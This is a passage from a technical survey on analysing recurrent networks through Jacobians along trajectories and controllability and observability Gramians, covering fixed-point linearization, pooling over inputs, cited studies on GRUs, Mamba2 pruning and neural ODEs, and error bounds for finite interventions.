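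Sussillo and Barak also replaced the averaging network with linear systems computed at 2,000 slow points, using the one nearest the current state at each moment. After 20 simulated seconds, the mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the newest pulse and 0.074 for shifting the previous pulse into the older memory. These correspond to typical errors of 0.08 and 0.27, for pulses that ranged from −1 to 1. The threshold for counting a point as slow was a compromise, because a stricter one gives better linearizations but leaves parts of the sheet uncovered. A later method, Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems, learns where to linearize instead.

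### Computation far from any fixed point

Linearization sometimes explains behaviour far from the fixed point. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input specifying the frequency. For each input, they found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with two unstable directions in which the state spirals outward. The rotation speed predicted by the eigenvalues closely matched the target frequency in all 51 cases, although the state never came near the fixed point. The approximation worked because the linear term of the expansion was at least twice as large as the quadratic term throughout the trajectories.

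In other networks, the fixed point explains very little. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained vanilla RNNs to imitate random processes that jump between a few hidden states, each with its own output probabilities. The networks received random noise as input and used a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, instead of tanh. Without input, all trajectories converged to a single fixed point, rather than to a separate one for each hidden state of the process. With noise, the network's state moved around closed orbits, staying longer in slow regions and jumping quickly between them.

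Torre and colleagues conclude that linearizing around the fixed point offers "limited insight" here. The noise has a mean of zero, so its first-order effects average out. Second-order effects, which grow with the noise's variance, sustain the orbit, and a linear system has none. Jacobians computed at other states were more useful. They had mostly shrinking modes in the slow regions and a few growing ones in the "kick zones" where jumps begin.

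In the network that imitated a two-state process, two groups of three neurons triggered the jumps. Silencing these "kick neurons" trapped the state in its current region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the next one. Within the slow regions, the total input to these neurons is strongly negative, so their ReLUs have a slope of zero. According to the Jacobian there, no small change in the input or the other units can activate them, although noise later does. The Jacobian can still show that editing the kick neurons directly has an effect, as it can for a saturated tanh unit.

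Linearizing a GRU around a fixed point also misses effects that pass through the update gate, because the update-gate term of the Jacobian is zero there. Directions that affect the output mainly through the update gate can therefore seem irrelevant at every fixed point but still matter while the network is processing a sentence.

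## How is the analysis carried out along an input-driven trajectory?

A network that reads a sentence receives a new input at every step and is usually far from any fixed point. The network's own run can then serve as the reference. Run it once on the inputs $x^*(0), x^*(1), \ldots$ and record the hidden states $h^*(0), h^*(1), \ldots$ that it visits. At every step, compute the recurrent Jacobian $A_t$ and the input Jacobian $B_t$ at $(h^*(t), x^*(t))$, and the derivative $C_t$ of the readout at $h^*(t)$. If a second run stays close to the first, the differences between them obey

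$$\delta h(t+1) \approx A_t\,\delta h(t) + B_t\,\delta x(t), \qquad \delta y(t) \approx C_t\,\delta h(t).$$

Control engineers call this a linear time-varying system. It requires no search for fixed points, and it has no drift term because the reference run satisfies the update equation exactly. It also keeps the update-gate term of a GRU's Jacobian, a term that vanishes at every fixed point. But the matrices describe only the neighbourhood of one run, and a different sentence gives different matrices.

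### Gramians for one trajectory

Let $\Phi(t+k,t) = A_{t+k-1}\cdots A_{t+1}A_t$ be the product of the recurrent Jacobians from step $t$ to step $t+k$, with the earliest on the right, and let $\Phi(t,t)$ be the identity. In this notation, the effect of a push of size $\varepsilon$ along $v$ at step $t$ is, as before,

$$e_k \approx \varepsilon\, C_{t+k}\,\Phi(t+k,t)\,v.$$

The observability Gramian at step $t$ becomes

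$$W_o(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{H} \Phi(t+k,t)^\top C_{t+k}^\top C_{t+k}\,\Phi(t+k,t).$$

The controllability Gramian adds up the effects of the last $K$ inputs on the present state:

$$W_c(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Phi(t,t-k+1)\,B_{t-k}B_{t-k}^\top\,\Phi(t,t-k+1)^\top.$$

Both matrices describe the hidden state at step $t$, but $W_c$ depends on the inputs before that step and $W_o$ depends on the inputs and outputs after it. If the three matrices are the same at every step, these formulas reduce to the Gramians of the constant linear system.

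For a classifier, only the output after the last word counts, so the sum for $W_o(t)$ has a single term. If that output is a single number, the only observable direction is its gradient with respect to $h(t)$, which can change direction at every word.

### Why eigenvalues of single Jacobians are not enough

If all the Jacobians had the same eigenvectors, their eigenvalues would simply multiply. In general they don't. Take a vanilla RNN in which two units excite each other with a weight of 2, and suppose that the inputs alternately saturate unit 2 and unit 1 while the other unit stays at the steepest part of its tanh. Treating the slope of a saturated unit as zero, the Jacobians are

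$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All the eigenvalues of $A_1$ and $A_2$ are zero, so applying either Jacobian twice in a row would reduce any small change in the state to zero. Yet when the two alternate, a small change in $h_2$ grows fourfold every two steps, because it passes to unit 1 and back to unit 2 at the steps when each can respond. If the inputs saturated unit 2 at both steps instead, the product would be $A_1A_1 = 0$.

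Conversely, perturbations can shrink along a trajectory even when every Jacobian has an eigenvalue above 1. Suppose that each of two units excites only itself, with a weight of 2, and that the inputs make the units' slopes alternate between $(1, 0.05)$ and $(0.05, 1)$. Each Jacobian then has an eigenvalue of 2, which would mean instability at a fixed point. But the product over two steps is 0.2 times the identity matrix, which shrinks every perturbation to a fifth of its size.

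The product of the Jacobians along the trajectory determines what happens to a push. The singular values of the individual Jacobians give only an upper limit, since a push can't grow by more than the product of the largest singular value at each step. This limit can be far above the actual growth. In the network with mutual excitation, the limit is 4 for both input patterns, but the actual growth factor is 4 for one and 0 for the other.

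### An example with two gated updates

Gates make the order of the inputs matter. An example is a GRU with two units, in which unit 2 feeds the candidate of unit 1 with a weight of 2 and the candidates have no other recurrent connections. The reset gates are half open, and the inputs act only on the update gates. If the state starts at zero, the candidates are also zero, so the state stays at zero whatever the update gates do. The Jacobian's terms that pass through the gates are zero too, which leaves only the retention term and the candidate term.

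One input, "copy", sets the update gates to $z = (0.8, 0.1)$, so unit 1 takes up most of its candidate and unit 2 keeps its value. The other, "erase", sets them to $z = (0.1, 0.9)$, so unit 1 keeps its value and unit 2 loses most of its own. The Jacobians are

$$A_{\text{copy}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{erase}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

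The output is $h_1$ after the second update. Multiplying the row $(1, 0)$ by the two Jacobians in the right order gives the effect of a unit push made before the first update:

| Order of inputs | Push on $h_1$ | Push on $h_2$ | Angle of the observable direction from the $h_1$ axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, then erase | 0.18 | 0.81 | 77° |
| Erase, then copy | 0.18 | 0.10 | 29° |

A push on $h_2$ has a larger effect when "copy" comes first, because information in unit 2 moves to unit 1 before unit 2 loses it. When "erase" comes first, little of that push is left to copy. The observable direction differs by 48 degrees between the two orders, although the network visits the same states and has the same two Jacobians in both. Comparing the eigenvalues of the products would miss this difference, because $AB$ and $BA$ always have the same eigenvalues, here 0.18 and 0.09.

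If we also counted the output at the moment of the push and after the first update, the most observable directions would be 55 and 3 degrees from the $h_1$ axis. An edit that works before one sentence may therefore do little before another, even from the same hidden state.

### Computing the Gramians

For a network with $p$ outputs and $n$ state coordinates, let $S_t$ be the matrix that stacks $C_{t+k}\Phi(t+k,t)$ for all $k$ from 0 to $H$. It has $p(H+1)$ rows and $n$ columns, and $W_o(t) = S_t^\top S_t$. Similarly, let $R_t$ hold the effects of past inputs on the present state as its columns, so that $W_c(t) = R_tR_t^\top$. The computation is as follows:

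1. Run the network on a sequence and store its states. For an LSTM, store both the cell state and the hidden output.
2. Backpropagate each output at each step of the horizon to $h(t)$. Each backward pass gives one row of $S_t$.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of $S_t$. Its right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of $W_o(t)$, and its squared singular values are the eigenvalues.
4. For the controllable directions, multiply each column of the past input Jacobians by the later recurrent Jacobians. This gives $R_t$, whose left singular vectors are the eigenvectors of $W_c(t)$.
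5. To combine the two, decompose the product $S_tR_t$. Its entries are the derivatives of future outputs with respect to past inputs, and its singular values are the Hankel singular values at step $t$.

Neither backpropagation nor forward-mode differentiation requires building the full Jacobian. Backpropagation multiplies a row vector by one Jacobian after another (vector-Jacobian products), and forward-mode differentiation does the same for column vectors. For a GRU with 256 coordinates, one backward step takes about $3n^2$, or 0.2 million, multiplications. With one output and a horizon of 10, the eleven rows take about 11 million in total. The alternative recursion, $W_o(t) = C_t^\top C_t + A_t^\top W_o(t+1)A_t$, takes about 34 million multiplications per step, plus those needed to build each Jacobian. It becomes competitive when the number of rows, $p(H+1)$, is much larger than $n$.

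A single backward pass from one output gives its gradient at every earlier step, so analysing all the steps of a sequence adds little computation. The outputs should be backpropagated separately, because backpropagating their sum gives the sum of the rows of $S_t$, in which effects of opposite sign cancel. Decomposing $S_t$ directly is more accurate than building $W_o$ first, because forming $W_o$ squares the singular values, and small ones are lost to rounding error. In single precision, this happens to singular values below roughly 0.0003 times the largest.

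A language model may have 50,000 outputs, one for each word in its vocabulary, and a horizon of 20 would then require over a million rows. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* suggests random output projections for such cases. To see how they work, give every output at every step an independent random weight with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\omega$ be the vector of these weights. Backpropagating the weighted sum gives $g = S_t^\top\omega$, and

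$$\mathbb{E}[gg^\top] = S_t^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\omega\omega^\top]\,S_t = W_o(t).$$

Averaging $gg^\top$ over many draws estimates the Gramian, and each draw takes one backward pass. If the weights are Gaussian, the estimated energy of a fixed direction has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/N}$ after $N$ passes, or 14% after 100. A direction with no first-order effect has zero estimated energy in every draw, apart from rounding, so sampling noise can't make it look relevant.

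All these derivatives hold the later inputs fixed. When a language model generates text, each word it outputs becomes the next input, so an intervention may change the later inputs too. The Gramian doesn't include the effect of those changes on the output.

### Pooling over inputs

Someone who wants to edit or monitor a network on many sentences needs directions that are useful beyond one trajectory. The obvious approach is to average the Gramians:

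$$\bar W_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_o^{(i)}.$$

The pooled Gramian $\bar W_o$ gives the average output energy over the sampled inputs: for a unit perturbation along $v$, this average is $v^\top\bar W_o v$. Energy cannot be negative, so the average is zero only if the energy is zero for every input in the sample. A direction with zero average energy is therefore irrelevant to the output, to first order, for all of these inputs.

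Small values are harder to interpret, because a direction with a small average can still have a large effect on a few inputs. Suppose that a push along $v$ evokes an energy of 1 on 99 inputs and 0 on the hundredth, while a push along $w$ evokes 0 on the 99 and 50 on the hundredth. The averages are 0.99 and 0.50, so an analyst who kept only the leading direction would discard $w$, despite its much larger effect on the hundredth input. If that effect were 1,000, $w$ would average 10 and rank first, although it does nothing on the other 99 inputs. Dividing each Gramian by its trace before averaging prevents one very sensitive input from dominating, but it further hides directions that matter on only a few inputs. In this example, it would reduce the average for $w$ to 0.01. For safety-related monitoring, where the rare inputs may be the important ones, it is better to also report the maximum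 or a high percentile of the energies, and to pool separately over groups of inputs that the network might process differently.

Averaging the Jacobians instead of the Gramians loses more information, because entries of opposite sign cancel. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) uses such an average to estimate effective connections in models of a simulated zebrafish's neural activity. It averages the one-step Jacobian over 11 artificial states, each with all neurons equally active, because gradients vanish where sigmoids saturate. The average can therefore reveal a connection that a single saturated state would hide, but it is less suitable for predicting effects over several steps. In the two-unit GRU, applying the average of the "copy" and "erase" Jacobians twice gives an observable direction 57 degrees from the $h_1$ axis, which is wrong whichever of the two steps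 comes first.

*Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression* gives some indication of how much sensitive directions differ between inputs, using a trained feedforward network that classifies handwritten digits and has four hidden layers of 256 units. Because the network has ten outputs, at most ten independent directions per layer can affect them to first order on any one image. After pooling over 256 images, however, the first three layers needed 218, 218 and 215 directions to account for 99.99% of the total sensitivity. The fourth needed ten, because a linear readout is sensitive to the same directions on every image. The threshold is strict, so many of the directions counted in the first three layers may matter very little, but the sensitive directions in those layers clearly vary between images. The counts also depend on the sample and may miss directions that become important if the inputs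 change.

### Comparing trajectories

Principal angles are a useful check, before pooling, of whether the trajectories share a subspace. If the orthonormal columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the $r$ most observable directions of each of two trajectories, the singular values of $Q_1^\top Q_2$ are the cosines of the $r$ principal angles. An angle of zero means that the subspaces share a direction, and if all the angles are 90 degrees, the subspaces are orthogonal. Comparing single eigenvectors is less reliable because, when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a tiny change in the Gramian can rotate their eigenvectors within the plane they span.

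The angles need a baseline. Two random $r$-dimensional subspaces of an $n$-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of $r/n$, which is 0.04 for ten directions out of 256. Trajectories with nearly the same input provide the opposite reference point. Principal angles also treat strong and weak directions alike, so it helps to report how much of one trajectory's sensitivity the other's subspace captures:

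$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(Q_1^\top W_o^{(2)} Q_1)}{\operatorname{tr}(W_o^{(2)})}.$$

In the two-unit GRU with only the final output counted, the observable direction for "copy, then erase" captures 44% of the sensitivity for "erase, then copy". A shared direction would therefore summarize these two inputs poorly. Like the Gramians, the angles depend on how the state is scaled, so comparing two trajectories of an LSTM requires the same scaling of the cell state and the hidden output for both.

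### Measuring control in a trained network

No published study appears to have computed both Gramians for a trained GRU or LSTM and compared them with interventions of several sizes. The closest work is *Characterizing control between interacting subsystems with deep Jacobian estimation* (Eisen, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025; revised May 2026). They trained an RNN with 128 units and no gates on a working-memory task. The network received two of four possible colours and, after a delay, a cue indicating which one to report. Half the units formed a "visual" area that received the inputs, and the other half formed a "cognitive" area that produced the output. The network answered every trial correctly.

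Eisen and colleagues asked how easily each area could drive the other. They split the recurrent Jacobian into blocks and treated one area's state as the input to the other. The off-diagonal block serves as $B_t$, and the receiving area's own block serves as $A_t$. From these they computed a continuous-time controllability Gramian over 10 time steps, with an integral in place of the sum. Its trace measures how easily one area drives the other on average, and its smallest eigenvalue measures how easily it does so in the hardest direction. By both measures, the visual area drove the cognitive area more easily than the reverse, and each area's control over the other became stronger with training. The visual area's influence was greatest early in the delay after the cue.

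Their main contribution is a method, JacobianODE, for estimating Jacobians when only recordings are available. A network outputs the Jacobian at each state, and training requires that integrating it along a path reproduces the recorded trajectory. It also requires that the integral around any closed loop is near zero, as it must be for a true derivative. The comparison method was a neural ODE, a network that predicts the state's rate of change and that one can differentiate afterwards. On the working-memory RNN, the share of variance explained ($R^2$) was:

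| Noise in training data | Trajectory, JacobianODE | Trajectory, neural ODE | Jacobian, JacobianODE | Jacobian, neural ODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.62 | 0.00 |

A model can predict the states almost perfectly and still have useless derivatives. The recorded states varied along only about 13 effective dimensions, while a typical Jacobian had an effective rank of about 106, so the recordings contained little information about most directions. The neural ODE failed partly because its layers were too small. With larger layers and 10% noise, its error came close to JacobianODE's.

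Eisen and colleagues then tried to steer the RNN by adding inputs to its visual area alone. On trials where the cue called for one colour, they tried to make the network report a particular wrong colour. They chose the inputs with iterative linear quadratic regulation, which linearizes the dynamics along a planned trajectory, improves the inputs, and repeats this up to 100 times. With JacobianODE's estimates, the network reported the intended wrong colour almost as often as with the true Jacobians, and far more often than with the other estimates.

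This is good evidence that trajectory Jacobians are useful for making large, deliberate changes to a network's behaviour. Because the controller relied on repeated linearization, its success doesn't show how far a single linearization can be trusted. Eisen and colleagues also computed no observability Gramian, so the study doesn't test a Gramian's predictions or show which single pushes on the hidden state would have changed the answer most.

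### Gramians for neural ODEs

Islam and Bhadani (2026), in *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs*, define both trajectory Gramians for neural ODEs and give rank tests for each. They stress that the tests are exact for the linearized system but only local indicators for the network. For example, if a system has several stable states, a full-rank Gramian near one of them doesn't mean inputs can move the system to another.

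Islam and Bhadani's experiment concerns an electrical circuit with a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor. Its state consists of the current and the capacitor's voltage, and the neural ODE learned their dynamics from 1,500 simulated trajectories. They compared Gramians of the true and learned systems, but not the trajectory Gramians they had defined. Instead, they added the squares and the product of the two variables to the state and estimated five-dimensional Gramians from small perturbations. The largest eigenvalues agreed closely, at 5.78 and 5.82 for controllability and 2.66 and 2.70 for observability.

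The circuit is a weak test for a time-varying method because it is linear, so its true Jacobian is the same at every state. The training data also used a constant voltage, so they contained no information about how the circuit responds to a different one. The agreement shows that the network learned the circuit's behaviour well near the training data, but it doesn't test whether Gramians can find output-relevant directions among a recurrent network's hidden units.

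### State scores for Mamba2

*GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026) works at a much larger scale, using a simplified form of balanced truncation to shrink Mamba2 language models. Each Mamba2 layer has a recurrent state whose update and readout coefficients depend on the layer's input but not on the state. For a given input sequence, the layer's recurrence is therefore exactly a linear time-varying system.

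GHOST scores each state channel $i$ by its size and its current output weight:

$$S_i^2 \propto \sum_t H_i(t)^2\,C_i(t)^2,$$

where the sum also runs over a set of calibration texts. The first factor stands in for controllability and the second for observability. A full observability score would include the channel's effect on later outputs, which Menezes and Kyrillidis leave out on the grounds that it decays quickly.

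This omission matters less for pruning than it seems to, because removing a channel at every step changes each output of the recurrence by exactly $H_i(t)C_i(t)$. The score therefore measures the squared error that removing this one channel causes in that output. A push at a single step, however, persists in the state and affects the output $k$ steps later through $C_i(t+k)$, so a channel whose output weight is zero now and large later would wrongly appear irrelevant.

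In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, removing half the channels by this score raised the perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, from 13.17 to 14.23. Removing half at random raised it to 17.77. When Menezes and Kyrillidis scored channels by the state's size alone, the perplexity was 14.56, and with the output weight alone it was 16.16. Most of the benefit at this level therefore came from the state's size, the controllability factor. After removing 90% of the channels, the perplexity was 25 with both factors, 33 with the output weight alone and 2,158 with the state's size alone.

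A gradient-based method did slightly better than GHOST at 50% pruning, with a perplexity of 13.94, but its perplexity rose to 4,255 at 70%, where GHOST reached 16.16. Menezes and Kyrillidis attribute this failure to computing all the gradients once, before any pruning, whereas GHOST updates its statistics after each layer. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether gradients identify the right channels in an unaltered network. GHOST also ranks only individual channels, not combinations of them, and the experiments remove channels permanently instead of changing the state at one step.

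### Feedforward networks

In a feedforward network, the layers can replace time steps. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression* uses the covariance of each layer's activations as the controllability Gramian and the pooled output Jacobians for observability. For the digit classifier, combining the two reduced the 1,024 hidden dimensions to 277. Projecting the activations onto these 277 directions lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 96.0%.

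The projection tests the directions by ablation, since it removes everything the method identifies as unimportant. But the study didn't compare it with projections onto random subspaces of the same size, so it is hard to know how much of the success depended on these particular directions. The study also trained smaller networks whose layer widths matched the ranks, and the digit classifier reached 95.5% accuracy. Those networks learned new weights, so their accuracy is evidence for the number of dimensions but doesn't test the chosen directions.

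*From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) analyses tiny feedforward networks at single inputs and finds that saturation makes units less controllable and can shift the dominant direction to other units. It stacks all the hidden layers into one state and defines observability by the direct derivative of the output with respect to that state. Only the last hidden layer connects directly to the output, so every earlier layer has zero observability by construction.

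In one of Moon's examples, leaving out the product of Jacobians hides the first hidden layer's clear effect on the output. The network has two hidden layers of two units each. The trajectory method multiplies the output derivative by the second layer's Jacobian, which gives sensitivities of 0.27 and −0.37 for the first layer's units. The second layer's units have sensitivities of 0.69 and −0.44.

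## How well do local directions predict interventions of finite size?

A Jacobian gives the exact effect of an infinitely small change to the state, but real interventions have a finite size, and an ablation can be as large as the state's natural variation. Theory bounds the linear prediction's error for such interventions, but the bounds are often too loose to be useful, so experiments are also needed.

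### How the error grows with size and horizon

Let $\delta_k$ be the true difference between the altered and unaltered hidden states $k$ steps after a push $\delta_0 = \varepsilon v$. One update turns it into

$$\delta_{k+1} = A_k\,\delta_k + \rho_k,$$

where $A_k$ is the recurrent Jacobian on the unaltered run and $\rho_k$ is the Taylor remainder, everything that the linear term leaves out. If moving the state by a distance $s$ changes the Jacobian by at most $Ls$, the remainder is at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\lVert\delta_k\rVert^2$. Doubling a small push therefore roughly quadruples the error and doubles the *relative* error.

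In a vanilla RNN, the second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.77 in magnitude, so the remainder of unit $i$ is at most $0.385\,(w_i^\top\delta)^2$, where $w_i$ is the unit's row of $W$ and $w_i^\top\delta$ is the change in the unit's total input. The bound depends on this change, not on the length of the push. In the three-unit toy network, a push of 0.1 on $h_3$ changes the input to $h_2$ by 0.2, so the error in the predicted output is at most 0.15, and the actual error is 0.06. For a push of 1, the bound is 15.4 and the error is 11.1. An LSTM has no such bound that holds at every state, because the cell state multiplies the forget gate and can grow far beyond 1.

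Over several steps the errors compound. The linear prediction leaves out every $\rho_j$, and the later Jacobians carry each of them forward, so the total error after $k$ steps is

$$E_k = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \Phi(k,j+1)\,\rho_j.$$

Suppose that no Jacobian at or between the two runs stretches a vector by more than a factor $a$. Then $\lVert\delta_j\rVert \le a^j\varepsilon$, and

$$\lVert E_k\rVert \le \tfrac{L}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\,(a^{k-1} + a^k + \cdots + a^{2k-2}).$$

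The table gives this bound as a share of $a^k\varepsilon$, the largest displacement that the linear prediction allows. The push size $\varepsilon$ satisfies $L\varepsilon/2 = 0.01$.

| Steps after the push | $a = 0.9$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 7% | 10% | 14% |
| 25 | 10% | 25% | 89% |
| 100 | 11% | 100% | 1,250 times |

If pushes shrink, the relative error levels off. If pushes persist, the error can grow in proportion to the horizon, and if they grow, the prediction soon becomes useless. These are worst cases, and in a real network the errors may partly cancel. But a network that holds information for a long time is close to the middle column, so small errors at each step can add up in the directions that matter most over long horizons.

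### Fixed points and the Hartman–Grobman theorem

The Hartman–Grobman theorem gives a stronger guarantee near hyperbolic fixed points, where no eigenvalue of the recurrent Jacobian has a magnitude of exactly 1. For discrete steps, the usual version also requires that no eigenvalue is zero. Near such a point, a continuous and reversible change of coordinates turns the nonlinear dynamics into the linear ones, so the network has the same stable and unstable behaviour there as its linearization.

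The theorem gives no limit on the error in a predicted effect, because it doesn't specify the size of the region and the change of coordinates may stretch distances unevenly.

Linearization alone can't establish whether a displacement along a line attractor will last. If $h^*$ and its neighbours along a direction $r$ are all fixed points, a small displacement along $r$ neither grows nor shrinks, so $J$ has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. But an eigenvalue of 1 doesn't guarantee that a displacement will last, because that also depends on terms the linearization discards. For example, the one-unit network $h(t+1) = \tanh(h(t))$ has a slope of 1 at its fixed point $h = 0$, so the linearization predicts that a push of 0.3 will last forever. The push actually falls to 0.24 after 10 steps and to 0.11 after 100. With the update $h + h^3$, which has the same slope at zero, it would grow.

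With a slightly smaller eigenvalue, the theorem applies, but the prediction hardly improves. For $h(t+1) = \tanh(0.999\,h(t))$, the fixed point is hyperbolic and the linear time constant is 1,000 steps. Each step reduces $h$ by about $0.001h$ through the linear term and $h^3/3$ through the cubic term. The two losses are equal at $h = 0.055$, and at $h = 0.3$ the cubic loss is 30 times the linear loss. The time constant is therefore accurate only for pushes well below 0.055.

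*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) cites the theorem to support fixed-point analysis. It acknowledges the problem with non-hyperbolic points but says that this hasn't seemed to be a major issue in practice. That may be true for explaining how a network performs its task, but predicting how much of an edit remains after 100 steps is more demanding.

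### What the observability theorems guarantee

With the later inputs held fixed, all the nonlinear network's outputs up to the horizon are a function of the hidden state at the time of the push. The derivative of this function is the matrix $S_t$, whose rows come from backpropagation. If $S_t$ has rank $n$, the same condition as in the rank test for a linear system, the inverse function theorem implies that the function is one-to-one near that state. Every sufficiently small push then changes some output within the horizon.

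A network can fail the test even if every hidden state gives a different output. Take a hidden state with a single coordinate $h$, a fixed point at zero and the readout $y = \tanh(2h) - 2\tanh(h)$. The readout's slope at zero is $2 - 2 = 0$, so the predicted effect of a push is zero at every horizon. But $y$ decreases as $h$ increases, so no two values of $h$ give the same output. A push of 0.1 changes the output by −0.002, and a push of 1 changes it by −0.56.

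A large push can also have no effect even when the linearization passes the test at almost every state. Two ReLU units can compute $|h|$ as $\max(h,0) + \max(-h,0)$. If both the output and the next state equal $|h|$, the slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, and the linearization passes on both sides. The linearization at 0.5 predicts that a push to −0.5 will lower the output by 1, but the push changes no output at any step. *On the Number of Observation Nodes in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Sun, Ching and Akutsu, 2026) makes the general point that observability of the separate linear pieces of such a system does not determine whether the whole system is observable.

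Global theorems compare any two states, however far apart. Albertini and Sontag proved one in 1994 for vanilla RNNs, which Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, restate. It covers tanh networks in which every unit receives input and no two units have equal or opposite input weights. Such a network is observable if it meets two conditions:

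- No direction is invisible to both the recurrent weights and the readout, meaning that no nonzero $v$ satisfies both $Wv = 0$ and $Cv = 0$.
- No group of units feeds only itself while the readout ignores it.

The two conditions are not equivalent, though Hasani and colleagues treat them as if they were. If $W$ is the identity matrix and the output is $h_1$ alone, the first condition holds and the second fails, because $h_2$ feeds only itself.

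A violation of the first condition holds for pushes of every size. If $Wv = 0$ and $Cv = 0$, the states $h$ and $h + \varepsilon v$ have the same output and the same next state for every $\varepsilon$. In the toy network this applies to $h_1$, so its zero in the Jacobian is correct even for a push of 100. Observability is a much weaker result, because it means only that *some* input sequence makes the outputs differ. That sequence need not be the sentence the network is reading, and the difference may be tiny.

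Nobody appears to have proved a comparable theorem for the full LSTM. Hasani and colleagues discuss its parts separately and conclude that the observable regions of the cell state are hard to define analytically, so they experiment on single cells.

For ReLU networks without inputs, Sun and colleagues prove that global observability requires observing at least $n/2$ of the $n$ units if the initial state can be any real vector. This is because the units that are active very far from the origin in some direction are, in general, exactly those that are inactive equally far in the opposite direction. On at least one side, then, no more than half the units are active. The next state from there depends on at most $n/2$ combinations of the present state's values, and the $m$ observed units add at most $m$ more. If $m$ is less than $n/2$, a push along any of the remaining directions changes no output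 at any step. With one observed unit out of 256, at least 127 dimensions have no effect on the output from such a state.

A trained network may never visit these states, and its ReLU states are never negative after the first update. The result is therefore a reason for caution about pushes to unusual states, rather than a prediction of what a typical edit will do. Sun and colleagues also describe the opposite extreme, where the weights, biases and initial state are all nonnegative. The ReLUs then never switch off, so the linear prediction is exact for any push that keeps the state nonnegative.

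Derivatives can also be zero in every direction even when finite changes to the state affect the output. Sun and colleagues construct a network of four binary units that switch on when a weighted sum crosses a threshold. Observing one unit for five steps distinguishes all 16 states, so any change to the state alters the observed sequence. But a threshold function is flat except at the jump, so a Jacobian would contain only zeros.

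### Bounding a finite push without linearizing

Incremental stability compares two runs of a network directly, without approximating either. The simplest form is contraction. An update is contracting in a region if some factor $\lambda < 1$ satisfies

$$\lVert F(h,x) - F(h',x)\rVert \le \lambda\,\lVert h - h'\rVert$$

for every input and every two states $h$ and $h'$ in the region. If the states also stay in the region, a push of size $\varepsilon$ has shrunk to at most $\lambda^k\varepsilon$ after $k$ steps, and its effect on a linear output is at most $\lVert C\rVert\lambda^k\varepsilon$. The push can be large, as long as it doesn't take the state out of the region. A vanilla RNN is contracting everywhere if the largest singular value of $W$ is below 1, because tanh never increases the distance between two numbers.

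This gives only an upper bound, so it can show that an effect is small but not that one is large, and it can't rank the directions. The bound is also loose for networks with long memory. If one mode has a time constant of 1,000 steps, $\lambda$ must be at least 0.999, so after 175 steps the bound still allows 84% of a push in any direction to remain, even if pushes in most directions decayed long before.

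Contraction also depends on how we measure distance. The two-dimensional system with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5 does not contract under ordinary distance, since a push on $h_2$ grows at first. If we multiply $h_2$ by 10 when measuring distance, the system contracts by a factor of 0.908 per step. But in ordinary units, the bound for a unit push on $h_2$ now starts at 10 instead of 1. After three steps the bound is 7.5, while the true effect on the output is 1.51.

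*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses contraction to explain the behaviour of recurrent networks that control an agent in mazes and video games. The agent repeats the same level several times and keeps its hidden state between attempts. Once it settles on a solution, the hidden state moves around a closed loop. Li and colleagues prove that a contracting network driven by a repeating input has exactly one such loop in the contracting region, and that every state in that region converges to it.

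Their evidence that trained networks contract is mixed. At 50 states along the loop of one maze-solving GRU, they found that every eigenvalue of the local linearization indicated decay, and concluded that the dynamics are strictly contractive. This doesn't follow, because a push can still grow over several steps, as it did under the two alternating Jacobians whose eigenvalues were all zero. Their better evidence comes from comparing pairs of runs that started almost together. Over 1,000 steps, the separation shrank on average in trained GRUs and Mamba networks, but grew in randomly initialized ones. This comparison avoids the problem with eigenvalues, but it doesn't give a bound for large pushes because the starting differences were tiny.

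### A fair test

Since the guarantees are loose, the direct approach is to push a trained network and compare the outcome with the prediction:

1. Record hidden states on ordinary data and compute their covariance $\Sigma$.
2. Choose steps in held-out sequences and compute $S_t$ at each, from the Jacobians along the trajectory.
3. Choose the most and least observable directions, the leading principal components and a set of random directions, all of length 1.
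4. Push along each direction in both signs, using the same sizes for all. A reasonable range is from 0.01 to 3 times the typical spread of a coordinate, $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/n}$.
5. Rerun the network on the same later inputs and record every output up to the horizon.
6. Plot the actual effect against the predicted effect, separately for each size and horizon.

Using the same length for every direction is fair because the observability Gramian ranks pushes of equal length. However, a push that is ordinary in one direction may be extreme in another, so the results should also give each push as a multiple of the state's standard deviation along $v$, $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}$. Otherwise, a failure caused by an extreme push in a low-variance direction could be mistaken for a failure of the ranking. For an LSTM, the cell state and hidden output need separate scaling first.

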